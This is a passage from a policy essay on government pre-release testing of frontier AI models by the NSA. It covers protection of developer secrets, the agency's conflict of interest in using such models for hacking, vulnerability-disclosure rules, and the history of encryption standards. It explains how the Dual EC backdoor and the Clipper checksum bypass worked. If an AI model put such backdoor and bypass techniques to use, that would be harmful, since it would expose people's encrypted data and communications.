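The short testing period is also a reason not to ask for everything. If testers have 21 working days, thousands of pages of training records will mostly go unread but could still leak. A short summary of the developer's own cyber tests would be more useful because it could show the NSA's staff where to start.

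### Protecting the developer's secrets

The order's conditions on government access guard against different kinds of loss. Confidentiality and nondisclosure rules limit who the testers can share information with. Cybersecurity rules are meant to stop outsiders from breaking in, while insider-risk rules address the risk from the testers. Intellectual-property rules are meant to stop anyone from copying the developer's methods.

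The order asks only that these protections be "appropriate", a word it doesn't define. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' analyses, pointed out that officials would settle the details later, including the safeguards for weights and trade secrets. The unpublished August framework adds secure storage and detailed access logs. Both are sensible, and logs are particularly useful against insiders, who are less likely to copy a file if they know someone will notice. But Mitchell reports that companies could not scan or photograph the framework when officials showed it to them, and have had to rely on memory. A developer that suspected a breach would have trouble checking it against the exact terms.

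Four matters are unspecified in the order, and the accounts of the framework don't settle them.

The first question is whether reviewers get their own copy of the model, because the answer affects all the others. The order requires only "access", which Northmoor could give by letting testers log in to its servers, although WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, described the review as giving the government a pre-release copy. Defense One notes that "access" can cover a service that the company controls, a version inside a government environment, or access for security testing. Officials have some reason to want their own copy, since parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the government's export dispute with Anthropic. But that reason is weaker for a model the agency will test for a month than for a tool it uses every day.

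The order also sets no deadline for deleting anything. Suppose Northmoor takes back Heron on 1 March. The NSA might still have the logs, a version its staff fine-tuned, and several exploits that Heron wrote. It might have good reason to keep some of these, for example to compare Heron with next year's models. But the fine-tuned version is a working copy of Heron with fewer safeguards, so keeping it would largely defeat the purpose of returning the original.

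The order itself doesn't limit the government to testing Heron, but it mentions "use" requirements, so the framework could set that limit. Without it, officials might use Heron's test results to choose suppliers, or the NSA might use Heron in its intelligence work. A company that agreed to a safety test may not have agreed to either use.

It is also unclear who else would receive the material. The order allows coordination "as appropriate" with agencies beyond the lead departments and their advisers. In September, people familiar with the framework told Mitchell that they still didn't know who would review the models or have access to them. Conner points out that nobody outside the process knows whether the framework would stop the United States from sharing a model with foreign governments. Criminal law already forbids officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, but Northmoor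 can't tell from this which agencies have that authority.

### The collected material as a target

A foreign spy who wants the secrets of five AI companies now has to break into all five, but if the government collected those secrets in one place, one break-in might be enough. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. It also expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and internal attack tests, and their answers would add to the material a spy could steal.

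Gold Eagle also collects unpatched flaws, and SC Media noted at its launch that the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data. Some proposals to improve the review could concentrate sensitive information further. The Federation of American Scientists includes Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already runs VINCE, among the research centres that could assess models independently. If the institute did both jobs without separating them, one intruder might find both the flaws and a model capable of exploiting them.

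The simplest protection is to collect less. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and a record of every file someone opens. They also think developers can do much of this by keeping the model on their own servers.

This creates a separate problem for the NSA, because running the tests on either side's computers would expose the other side's secrets. If NSA staff sent classified tasks to Northmoor's servers, Northmoor could read the secret benchmark and might even train its next model on it. If Northmoor sent Heron to the NSA, the NSA would hold the model's weights.

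Researchers are working on ways to test a model when the model, the data or the benchmark has to stay secret. In March 2026, NIST's *Announcement* (2026) introduced an agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for joint work on private data, to study such tests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a test in which neither side had to reveal its material to the other. One tool for these tests is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. Charnock and colleagues caution that these methods must become faster and easier to run before evaluators can rely on them at scale. A hacking test that uses tens of millions of tokens per attempt would be demanding to run this way.

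In the meantime, Northmoor and the NSA could use an old-fashioned method. Northmoor's engineers could install Heron on an isolated machine at a secure site, the NSA's staff could run their tasks there, and people from both sides could watch a technician wipe the machine on the last day. They would still have to agree on who keeps the logs and for how long.

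## Can an agency that spies with AI models judge them fairly?

The NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models and runs an agency that wants to use those models to break into foreign networks. A new hacking tool is most valuable to the agency while few others have it, so the agency's interests don't always match those of a developer who wants to sell a model or a hospital that wants to search its own systems for flaws.

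There is no public evidence that the NSA has skewed its assessment of a model to serve its own interests. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tests are secret and the review may barely have started. Most of the risks below are predicted from the agency's incentives. The exception is its practice of keeping software flaws secret, which did documented harm long before Mythos.

### What the NSA does with the models

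The NSA was among the organisations that got early access to Mythos Preview. *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) relayed reports that the agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft software and comparing it with other tools. This could be purely defensive work, since American government offices depend on Microsoft products. But foreign governments use them too, and once Microsoft has repaired a flaw, the NSA can no longer rely on it to spy abroad.

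In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Mythos for hacking, according to Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*. A handful of Anthropic's engineers were working inside the agency to help customise the model. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful against countries such as China or Iran. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations, report claims* notes that the sources didn't know whether the engineers were helping with active operations. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says it is also unclear whether anyone had used Mythos in a live operation.

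A *New York Times* report in August, relayed by Defense One, was more cautious. Current and former officials said the NSA was using Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Together, the reports are good evidence that the NSA is studying the model for attack as well as defence, but they don't establish that the agency has used it to break into anything.

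The NSA used AI models for spying during the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic, and got exceptions so that it could continue. Its effort to keep using the models shows that it values them.

Later in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all the models, and added, "we're going to take advantage of that". He said that the NSA had used AI for decades, but that the newest systems' abilities had changed what was possible.

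*America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) had argued in April that the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking command, need models from every American developer because nobody knows which company will be ahead next. That is a sound reason for the agencies to want every model as customers, but not as testers. Testing requires access to a model for a few weeks, whereas spying requires it for as long as the model stays useful. Kosiba's remarks covered both uses without separating them.

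### The order to adopt models quickly

On 5 June 2026, three days after he signed the order on pre-release review, Trump signed a second directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directed the military and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It gave them 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly bring in the best models from several suppliers.

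The Biden-era directive that the memorandum replaced had already told the NSA to build classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The NSA was to coordinate this work with the civilian institute that later became CAISI, and the institute was the companies' main contact. The memorandum's bigger changes are that the NSA's director now makes the final decision and that the agency has a formal duty to quickly adopt the same products.

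Testing AI models and using them for intelligence work require the same people. If the NSA has twenty experts who can use a new model well, they can't put Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, to use during the weeks they spend testing it. The memorandum sets deadlines for adoption, and a manager who misses one will have to explain why, but the June order sets no minimum length or depth for a test.

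They also change the relationship with developers. Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure that no company can switch off or degrade a system that the military depends on, and must cancel contracts, with limited exceptions, if a company repeatedly acts against its policies. Northmoor, Heron's developer, might be negotiating over a review with the same department that could end its largest contract, so it would probably be slow to complain about an unfair test.

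The memorandum does not order agencies to get models before everyone else, though. Its stated purchasing aim is to close the gap "between what is available to the public and to our national security workforce". That clause gives officials no support for holding back a public release to preserve a secret lead, although the introduction refers to a lasting advantage over adversaries. The NSA must also send its standard methods for testing national security AI to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director for review. This is a useful check on the methods, but it seems to apply to systems that agencies adopt, and the memorandum doesn't extend it to individual decisions under the June order.

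### Delaying a release to keep an advantage

Government hackers rely on flaws that nobody has repaired. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how AI threatens this supply, because defenders with a good model can find the same flaws. As long as Heron stays off the market, fewer defenders are using it to search for flaws, though the NSA may already have it.

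The order doesn't give the NSA power to block a release, but the agency could use all 30 days when ten would do, ask for more time, or argue for a shorter list of trusted partners. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a test was slow because the agency was being careful or because it wanted to delay the release.

Delaying a model's release by a month would gain the agency little for an ordinary secret flaw. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND found that secret flaws in one collection typically lasted about seven years, and a month is little more than 1% of that. The delay could be worth much more if defenders would otherwise find hundreds of the agency's flaws in the first weeks after the release. But the advantage also depends on foreign hackers having no similar model, and Semafor put the best open models less than a year behind the leading ones.

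Two episodes from 2026 bear on this risk, but neither proves it. In the spring, the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to more companies when the NSA already had the model. The delay may have been meant to benefit the NSA, but officials may also have simply feared that criminals would get the model, and the reports attributed the decision to the White House, not the NSA. In June, when the government forced Anthropic's newer models off the market, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 too, which makes it less likely that the withdrawal was meant to give the agency a head start.

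### Going easy on a model the agency needs

Suppose the NSA has built its best tools on Northmoor's models, and Heron scores at the threshold. Calling Heron a covered model might frighten Northmoor's customers or encourage another department to restrict it. The NSA learned from the June withdrawal that such a restriction can interrupt its own work, so the agency's director would have a reason to decide that Heron falls just below the threshold.

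A competitor might worry about this more than Northmoor would. Anthropic has had engineers inside the NSA, and the NSA's staff presumably know Anthropic's models better than most. Another developer with a model near the threshold can't tell whether this makes the staff stricter with Anthropic, because they know what its models can do, or more lenient, because they depend on them.

The agency may also have the opposite incentive. The order offers the government early access only to covered models, so an agency that wants access to all models has a reason to set the threshold low. The two biases would not necessarily cancel out, because the agency could satisfy both by setting a low threshold and quietly exempting its favourite suppliers, which would be the least fair outcome. This is speculation about incentives. No developer has publicly shown that it happened, and the unpublished threshold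 makes it hard to prove or disprove.

### Keeping the flaws that a test turns up

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. When government hackers find one, they can tell the maker or keep it to use against a target. Telling the maker means everyone who runs the software can be protected, including the people the NSA spies on, but keeping the flaw secret leaves American hospitals and banks exposed too.

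The NSA director once made this choice alone, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a report by Jason Healey and graduate students at Columbia University. That did little harm when the Soviet Union used its own equipment, because breaking into that equipment put no American company at risk. With the internet, friends and enemies began to use the same products.

Since 2010 the U.S. government has had a shared procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose the zero-days its agencies find. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. Zetter describes the steps in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description and a recommendation to a secretariat, which has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those agencies have five days to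 say how disclosure would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, a review board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to do so. Otherwise, the board reconsiders a year later, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting the flaw.

The current charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. The board includes civilian departments such as the Treasury and Commerce as well as the NSA and the CIA. The NSA, which perhaps has the most to lose from disclosure, also provides the secretariat.

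Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had kept the other ten secret in at least one earlier year. If the 90% rate held for the new flaws, the government kept about three secret that year, which fits Healey's estimate that it probably keeps fewer than ten a year. But the appendix doesn't give the number kept secret, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the 39 were fixed.

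The figures also leave out flaws that never reach the board. Zetter reports that agencies can skip the review for a flaw they bought under a nondisclosure agreement or got from a foreign government on similar terms. The U.S. Code requires yearly reports to the intelligence committees, including the number of flaws excluded from review, but the review process is set by policy rather than law, so a president can change it.

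From 2010 to 2013, only the NSA reviewed security flaws, and it did so without the other agencies that the charter required, according to Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools that broke into network equipment from Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet. Healey concluded that the agency almost certainly should have told the three companies about the flaws. The next year, attackers used another stolen NSA exploit in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published the 2017 charter partly because of such leaks.

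### Does the process cover flaws found with AI?

On an ordinary reading, the charter applies whenever the government learns of a new flaw that isn't publicly known, whether a person or a model found it. If NSA testers ask Heron to attack a copy of Windows and it finds a zero-day, they should submit the flaw.

The June order's nondisclosure conditions are meant to protect the developer's secrets. But if the unpublished framework defines those secrets to include everything Heron produces, NSA lawyers might argue that the nondisclosure exemption covers a Windows flaw found by Heron, so the flaw needs no review. One sentence in the framework could rule out this reading, which would be strained because Northmoor has no interest in hiding a flaw in Microsoft's product.

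The number of flaws is a bigger problem. A board could discuss every case when the government disclosed 39 flaws in a year, but Anthropic says Mythos Preview has found thousands. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argue that the process must change because AI will find so many flaws. Officials facing a thousand cases would probably sort them by a general rule, and whether that rule favoured disclosure would matter far more than any single vote. Healey told Zetter that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making secrecy the default.

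AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw, because other people's models may find it. The RAND study estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 6% of secret flaws each year. If the government keeps ten flaws and each has an independent 6% chance of rediscovery, the chance that outsiders find at least one within a year is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

If AI tripled the rate to 18%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would rise to about 86%. It is hard to doubt that AI pushes the rate up. Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) includes the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber official, who points to AI-enabled discovery in both the United States and China. A board that took this seriously would disclose more vulnerabilities than it used to.

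Most flaws that outsiders report to Gold Eagle should fall outside the 2017 charter, which excludes flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. The government also can't keep such a flaw secret for long if its finder is free to publish it. But a repair can take weeks, and the order doesn't prohibit using a reported flaw in the meantime. The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA in forming the clearinghouse, and The Record lists the Pentagon among the clearinghouse's supporters, so it is reasonable to ask whether NSA hackers can read the reports.

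No public evidence shows that the agencies have exploited a reported vulnerability. But suspicion alone could do damage, since Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find, according to GovCIO Media. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues for leaving disclosure to researchers and companies, partly on the grounds that a state-run system would suffer from national security groupthink. A simpler remedy would be a published promise that nobody may use reports made to Gold Eagle for an attack or submit them to the equities process.

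### What the NSA's defenders can reply

The NSA would have a conflict of interest even if its testers were the best in the world. Defenders of the arrangement usually argue that it takes an attacker to judge an attack tool. They are right about measurement, but their argument only concerns the NSA's competence.

The NSA also has a defensive role. *After the Flood* recounts that the agency's own hackers wanted to disclose some flaws because they were so dangerous. People who break into networks for a living know better than most what would happen if someone else did it, and they care about that. This makes a crude bias in the agency's judgment of AI models less likely.

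However, the NSA is directly responsible for only some networks. It can sometimes protect a military system quietly, for example by blocking suspicious traffic, while the flaw remains in everyone else's software. Its defensive work is also not entirely separate from its spying. Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* describes the agency's cybersecurity directorate as focusing on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence.

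The NSA director must also consult other officials before designating a model, which makes it harder to hide a plainly self-serving decision from the rest of the government. Consultation is a weaker check when an adviser has little capacity, as with CISA after its staff cuts, or shares the NSA's interests, as may be true of the acting national cyber director, who also heads the intelligence community. The NSA director can also ignore the advice of everyone consulted.

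### Testing the remedies

Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that an agency with conflicting goals tends to neglect any goal that is hard to measure and interferes with one that is easier to measure. The US Forest Service, for example, can count the timber it sells much more easily than it can measure the health of a forest.

The reasoning comes from a 1991 economics paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, which analysed a worker with two tasks whose employer can measure only one of them well. In the simplest version, the worker cares only about the total hours worked, and so spends them all on whichever task pays more per hour. As the employer rewards the measurable task more, the worker does the other one worse.

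The NSA fits this pattern rather well. Its superiors notice when it produces valuable intelligence, but nobody notices when it judges a model fairly, because a fair judgment has no visible result. The theory therefore predicts that fairness will suffer without anyone intending it. Tests will start late, close results won't be rechecked, and the best people will be busy with other work. This seems more likely than a plot to delay a competitor's model.

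One remedy is for the NSA to give its testers their own budget and managers, and bar them from moving to hacking operations during a review. That would stop the agency from taking testers away whenever it was busy. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, tried something similar in 1961 by giving its regulatory staff a separate director. But the same commissioners remained in charge of both jobs. Doubts about their impartiality persisted, and in 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave regulation to a new agency. Separate NSA testers would have the same weakness if they still reported to the NSA director.

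Separation also has a drawback, since attackers and defenders learn from each other. In 2013 an expert panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. In 2016 the NSA instead merged that arm with its spying side.

Limits on use look more promising, at least for software flaws. The framework could allow the NSA to use an unreleased model only for testing, and require its staff to report any new flaw straight to the software's maker, with no vote on whether to keep it secret. The agency would lose little, because a benchmark mostly uses known flaws in prepared programs and should rarely turn up new ones. The NSA could still buy the model for its other work. Someone outside the agency would have to check the logs, or the limit would depend on trusting the NSA to follow it. Limits on use also wouldn't prevent a biased decision on the threshold.

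The most direct remedy for that is a different final decision-maker. Biber cautions that splitting an agency's goals among new agencies doesn't end the conflict between them, because the agencies then fight each other. A civilian who bore the blame for every missed danger might label every model. But an open disagreement between two agencies is easier to see and correct than a compromise one director makes privately.

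Another option, between mere advice and a new decision-maker, is to require the NSA director to answer CISA's objections in writing. Since 1986 the federal regulator that licenses hydroelectric dams has had a similar duty to adopt the wildlife agencies' recommendations or publish its reasons for refusing. J. R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman's *Public Agencies as Lobbyists* (2005) found that this gave those agencies real influence. The duty would probably work less well for the NSA, because courts can enforce the dam rules, while the June order creates no enforceable rights and a classified answer would have few readers.

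A stronger version could be modeled on the equities process. To keep even one Windows flaw secret, the NSA generally has to persuade other agencies, which can outvote it. But its director can decide alone whether to designate Heron. A similar board could settle disputed designations within the 30-day review, since members of the equities board already respond within five days.

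## What happened when the NSA shaped civilian security standards before?

The NSA's conflict of interest over AI models is mostly predicted from its incentives, but the agency has a long record of shaping civilian encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Since the 1970s the US government has published encryption standards, and companies worldwide have built them into their products. The NSA wants American banks to have strong encryption and foreign governments to have weak encryption, which is impossible if both use the same standard. It helped write several of these standards, and enough information has since become public to judge most of them.

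### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, requested proposals for a standard way to encrypt unclassified government data. IBM submitted a design in response to a second request in 1974. The bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the proposals, and in 1977 it adopted IBM's design as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

DES uses a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman soon estimated that a $20 million machine could find the right one in about a day, according to O'Reilly's *Breaking DES*. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 64-bit key would have taken the same machine about 256 days, and a 48-bit key less than six minutes.

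The NSA wanted a 48-bit key for the Data Encryption Standard, IBM started from 64 bits, and they compromised on 56, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an NSA history that the agency declassified in 2007. Staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gave the public a milder account in *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978). Their unclassified summary said that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" but had not tampered with the design, and it didn't mention 48 bits.

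Outsiders also worried about the S-boxes, eight tables that DES uses to replace one group of bits with another. The bureau had published the tables, but IBM wouldn't fully explain how it had chosen the numbers in them. In September 1976 the bureau held a workshop to get expert opinions on the mathematics, according to Branstad, Gait and Katzke's *Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*. The experts thought DES was sound, but some complained that they couldn't fully assess it without the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked it to keep private some of what it had learned during testing, and many people suspected a secret weakness.

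Critics who suspected the NSA of weakening the S-boxes in DES were wrong. Around 1990, the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Don Coppersmith, who had helped design DES at IBM, explained that the IBM team had known about the attack since 1974 and had built the S-boxes to resist it.

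The attack works by comparing two messages. DES combines each piece of a message with part of the key before looking it up in an S-box, using an operation written ⊕ that gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. An attacker who doesn't know the key *k* can't tell what goes into the S-box. But if the attacker has two pieces *a* and *b* encrypted with the same key, the key cancels out of the difference between them:

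(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

If an S-box usually turned a particular input difference into the same output difference, an attacker could follow the pattern through all 16 rounds of DES and work back to the key. IBM's designers therefore required that, for any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs could give the same output difference. This gives the pattern at most a one-in-four chance of surviving each S-box involved. If the S-boxes act independently, its chance of surviving ten of them is less than one in a million.

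After talks with the NSA, IBM did not explain how it had designed the S-boxes, because doing so would have revealed the attack to other countries. Coppersmith is defending his own work, but anyone can check the tables against his criteria. It is less clear how much credit the NSA deserves. Johnson wrote in his history that the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes, while the Senate staff wrote only that it "indirectly assisted".

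The critics were right that the key was too short, though proving it took longer than some of them expected. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. The NSA had helped produce a cipher that resisted mathematical shortcuts but was weak against very large computers, and the agency had more of those than anyone else. This suited its aim of protecting American data from most enemies while keeping some chance of reading everyone else's. The NSA apparently did think DES was good enough for business, since it recommended that the Federal Reserve use it to transfer funds.

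### Congress takes the job away from the NSA

With DES, a civilian bureau took the NSA's advice but had the final say. President Ronald Reagan changed this in September 1984 with a directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It made the NSA director the "national manager" for the security of government communications and computers, with authority to approve all standards and to run a centre to evaluate and certify systems. It covered "other sensitive, but unclassified" information as well as classified data. The Commerce Department could issue computer security standards only with the approval of a steering group that included the defense and Treasury secretaries but not the commerce secretary.

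This looks a lot like the arrangement in the June order. The NSA also seems to have wanted the directive. The privacy group EPIC's page *Computer Security Act of 1987* quotes an internal NSA memo saying the agency had "engineered" it.

In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which defined "sensitive" so broadly that it could include economic, agricultural and industrial data. Raymond Kammer, a senior official at the standards bureau, told Congress that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). The company behind Nexis, a commercial news database, feared that officials would restrict what it could sell. After negotiations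 with Congress, the White House withdrew the policy in March 1987.

Banks had a different complaint, which was that the NSA had announced it would not recertify DES after 1988. A manager at BankAmerica testified that the announcement had slowed work on protecting electronic transfers. The agency may have had a good technical reason, because DES used a short key. But the banks had built their systems around a standard the government had told them to trust, and they had little say when the NSA withdrew its support.

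The NSA's supporters made much the same arguments as they do now. Donald Latham, a Pentagon official, pointed out that cabinet-level civilians sat at the top of the structure. General William Odom, the NSA director, warned that giving the bureau its own programme would duplicate work the NSA already did well. Kammer supported the bill to strengthen his bureau, but admitted that the NSA had some skills the bureau was unlikely ever to acquire. The CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation* records that the NSA had opposed an earlier version of the bill.

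Congress passed the bill in December 1987, and Reagan signed it the next month. The *Computer Security Act of 1987* (U.S. Congress, 1988) had the bureau set security standards for unclassified federal computers. The bureau had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only to the extent that it found them suitable. The president could overrule a standard, but had to do so personally and publish a notice. The Act concerned the government's own computers, so it probably wouldn't have prevented the June order. Still, Congress had considered whether the NSA should judge civilian security and decided that it should advise instead.

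The NSA regained some of its influence within about a year. In 1989 it signed a memorandum with the bureau, by then renamed NIST. *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (Socolar, 1989) analysed the agreement for Congress's auditors. A working group with three members from each agency would review certain security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies couldn't agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, who could pass it to the president. NIST couldn't proceed in the meantime, so the NSA could delay a project just by objecting. NIST also agreed to accept the NSA's ratings of secure computer systems without evaluating the systems itself.

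NIST thought the review covered only new research, not finished standards. Socolar acknowledged that strong leadership at Commerce might keep the NSA in an advisory role, but he saw in the memorandum "an influence the act was designed to diminish".

### The Clipper chip

According to EPIC, the 1989 working group later developed the Clipper chip. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting police with legal authority listen in. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key in two halves, one at NIST and the other at a Treasury office. Officials would need both halves to decrypt a call.

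The NSA designed Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine it, including Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. In July 1993 they reported finding no significant weakness. They seem to have been right. After the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, cryptographers broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but not the full cipher.

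The flaw was in a part of the system that the experts' report hadn't covered. Before decrypting a message, a Clipper chip checked that it came with a block of data the police could use to identify the sender's chip and recover the key for that conversation. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T who had obtained a prototype device with the same system, noticed that the chip tested this block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a random fake would pass one time in 65,536. A user could keep trying fakes until one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then use the government's strong cipher without the police being able to recover the key. The delay made this awkward for phone calls but not for e-mail.

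Clipper sold poorly, and the government abandoned it within a few years. Most objections were about privacy and trust rather than Blaze's discovery. But Blaze, a single outsider, found a problem that a careful secret review had missed, once he had a device to experiment with.

### Dual EC

The strongest evidence against the NSA comes from Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006. Computers need random numbers to make encryption keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys without breaking the cipher.

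Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The NSA supplied two fixed points on the curve, *P* and *Q*. From its current secret number *s*, the generator computes *sQ*, which provides its output, and *sP*, which provides its next secret number. Working back from *sQ* to *s* is too hard for any existing computer. But suppose that whoever chose the points picked a number *d* and made *P* equal to *dQ*. That person can multiply the output by *d*:

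*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives them the generator's next secret number, which lets them predict all its later output. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possible values for the missing bits.

Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. The public formulas let them prove that a backdoor was possible, but they couldn't prove that anyone knew *d*. NIST left the generator in its standard, and products that needed government certification had to use the NSA's points. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, indicated that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards, including this one. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and dropped it in April 2014.

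The NSA has never confirmed the backdoor, but most cryptographers now accept that it exists. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, states flatly that the agency put it there. An NSA research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as researchers found the possible trapdoor.

A backdoor may also be useful to people who didn't build it. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which used Dual EC with Juniper's own point. Researchers worked out that intruders had replaced that point with their own, which probably let them decrypt customers' traffic.

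### The review group's advice

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed a panel of five experts, including Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In December 2013, the panel recommended that the government split off the NSA's defensive arm, and that it support encryption standards and not subvert them.

The review group wanted the split because an agency that breaks into systems has trouble being trusted to secure them, and companies would hesitate to share their weaknesses with it. A separate agency, still within the Defense Department, could have consulted the NSA's hackers. The administration didn't adopt the idea, and in 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive work instead. In 2019 it created a new Cybersecurity Directorate, partly because defence had become less visible after the merger. This gave defence a separate organisation within the NSA again, but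 not the independence the review group had wanted, since the directorate still answers to the NSA director.

### The unexplained seeds

The NSA was also suspected, apparently wrongly, of planting a weakness in a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000. The curves later became very widely used. The designers had made each one by running a starting number, called a seed, through a scrambling function. This prevents anyone from choosing a weak curve and working back to its seed. But someone with enough computers could have tried huge numbers of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only they knew about.

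The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. According to the best available account, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made them from a joke phrase about deserving a raise, then forgot the exact words. Weis's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* includes a 2019 reply from NIST saying it had no documents on the subject.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) solved the puzzle in October by showing that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started with the time on the computer's clock. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) wrote a separate program to check this and got the same seeds, with dates from May 1997 to April 1998.

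This makes a deliberate backdoor much less likely, because it leaves so few seeds to choose from. In 2017 two critics described an attack that relied on 70 bits of freedom, or about 10²¹ possible seeds. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have picked any of those seconds and any of the first 16 suitable seeds each one produced, it would have had only about a billion options, or 30 bits, a trillion times fewer than the attack needed. About half the generator's suitable seeds never appeared in the standard, for unknown reasons, but the figure of 16 allows generously for this.

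Few specialists had seriously believed in the backdoor. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) had argued that it was implausible for the NSA to have relied on a weakness that outside researchers had failed to find for more than 15 years. Yet the suspicion lasted for decades and harmed confidence in a sound standard. A one-page note in 1997 explaining how the agency had made the seeds could have prevented most of this.

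### What carries over to testing models

Dual EC is good evidence that the NSA was once willing to use its position as a trusted adviser to help its spies. It doesn't show that the agency will put a backdoor in AI models. A bad encryption standard weakens every product that uses it, but a biased test doesn't change the model. If the NSA misjudged Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, either the developer would suffer from an unfair label or the public would miss a warning it should have had. The agency's motive is also less clear. With encryption, it wanted ciphers it could break. It already uses AI models in its own work, and it may have reasons to judge them too strictly or too leniently.

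Outside checking carries over least well to AI benchmarks. Biham and Shamir could test DES because the bureau had published it, and Shumow and Ferguson needed only the formulas to analyze Dual EC. Outsiders can't test a classified benchmark this way. A panel of cleared experts might help, as with Clipper, but it should examine the whole procedure, because a benchmark's tasks could all be excellent while the threshold was arbitrary or the testers gave different models different tools.

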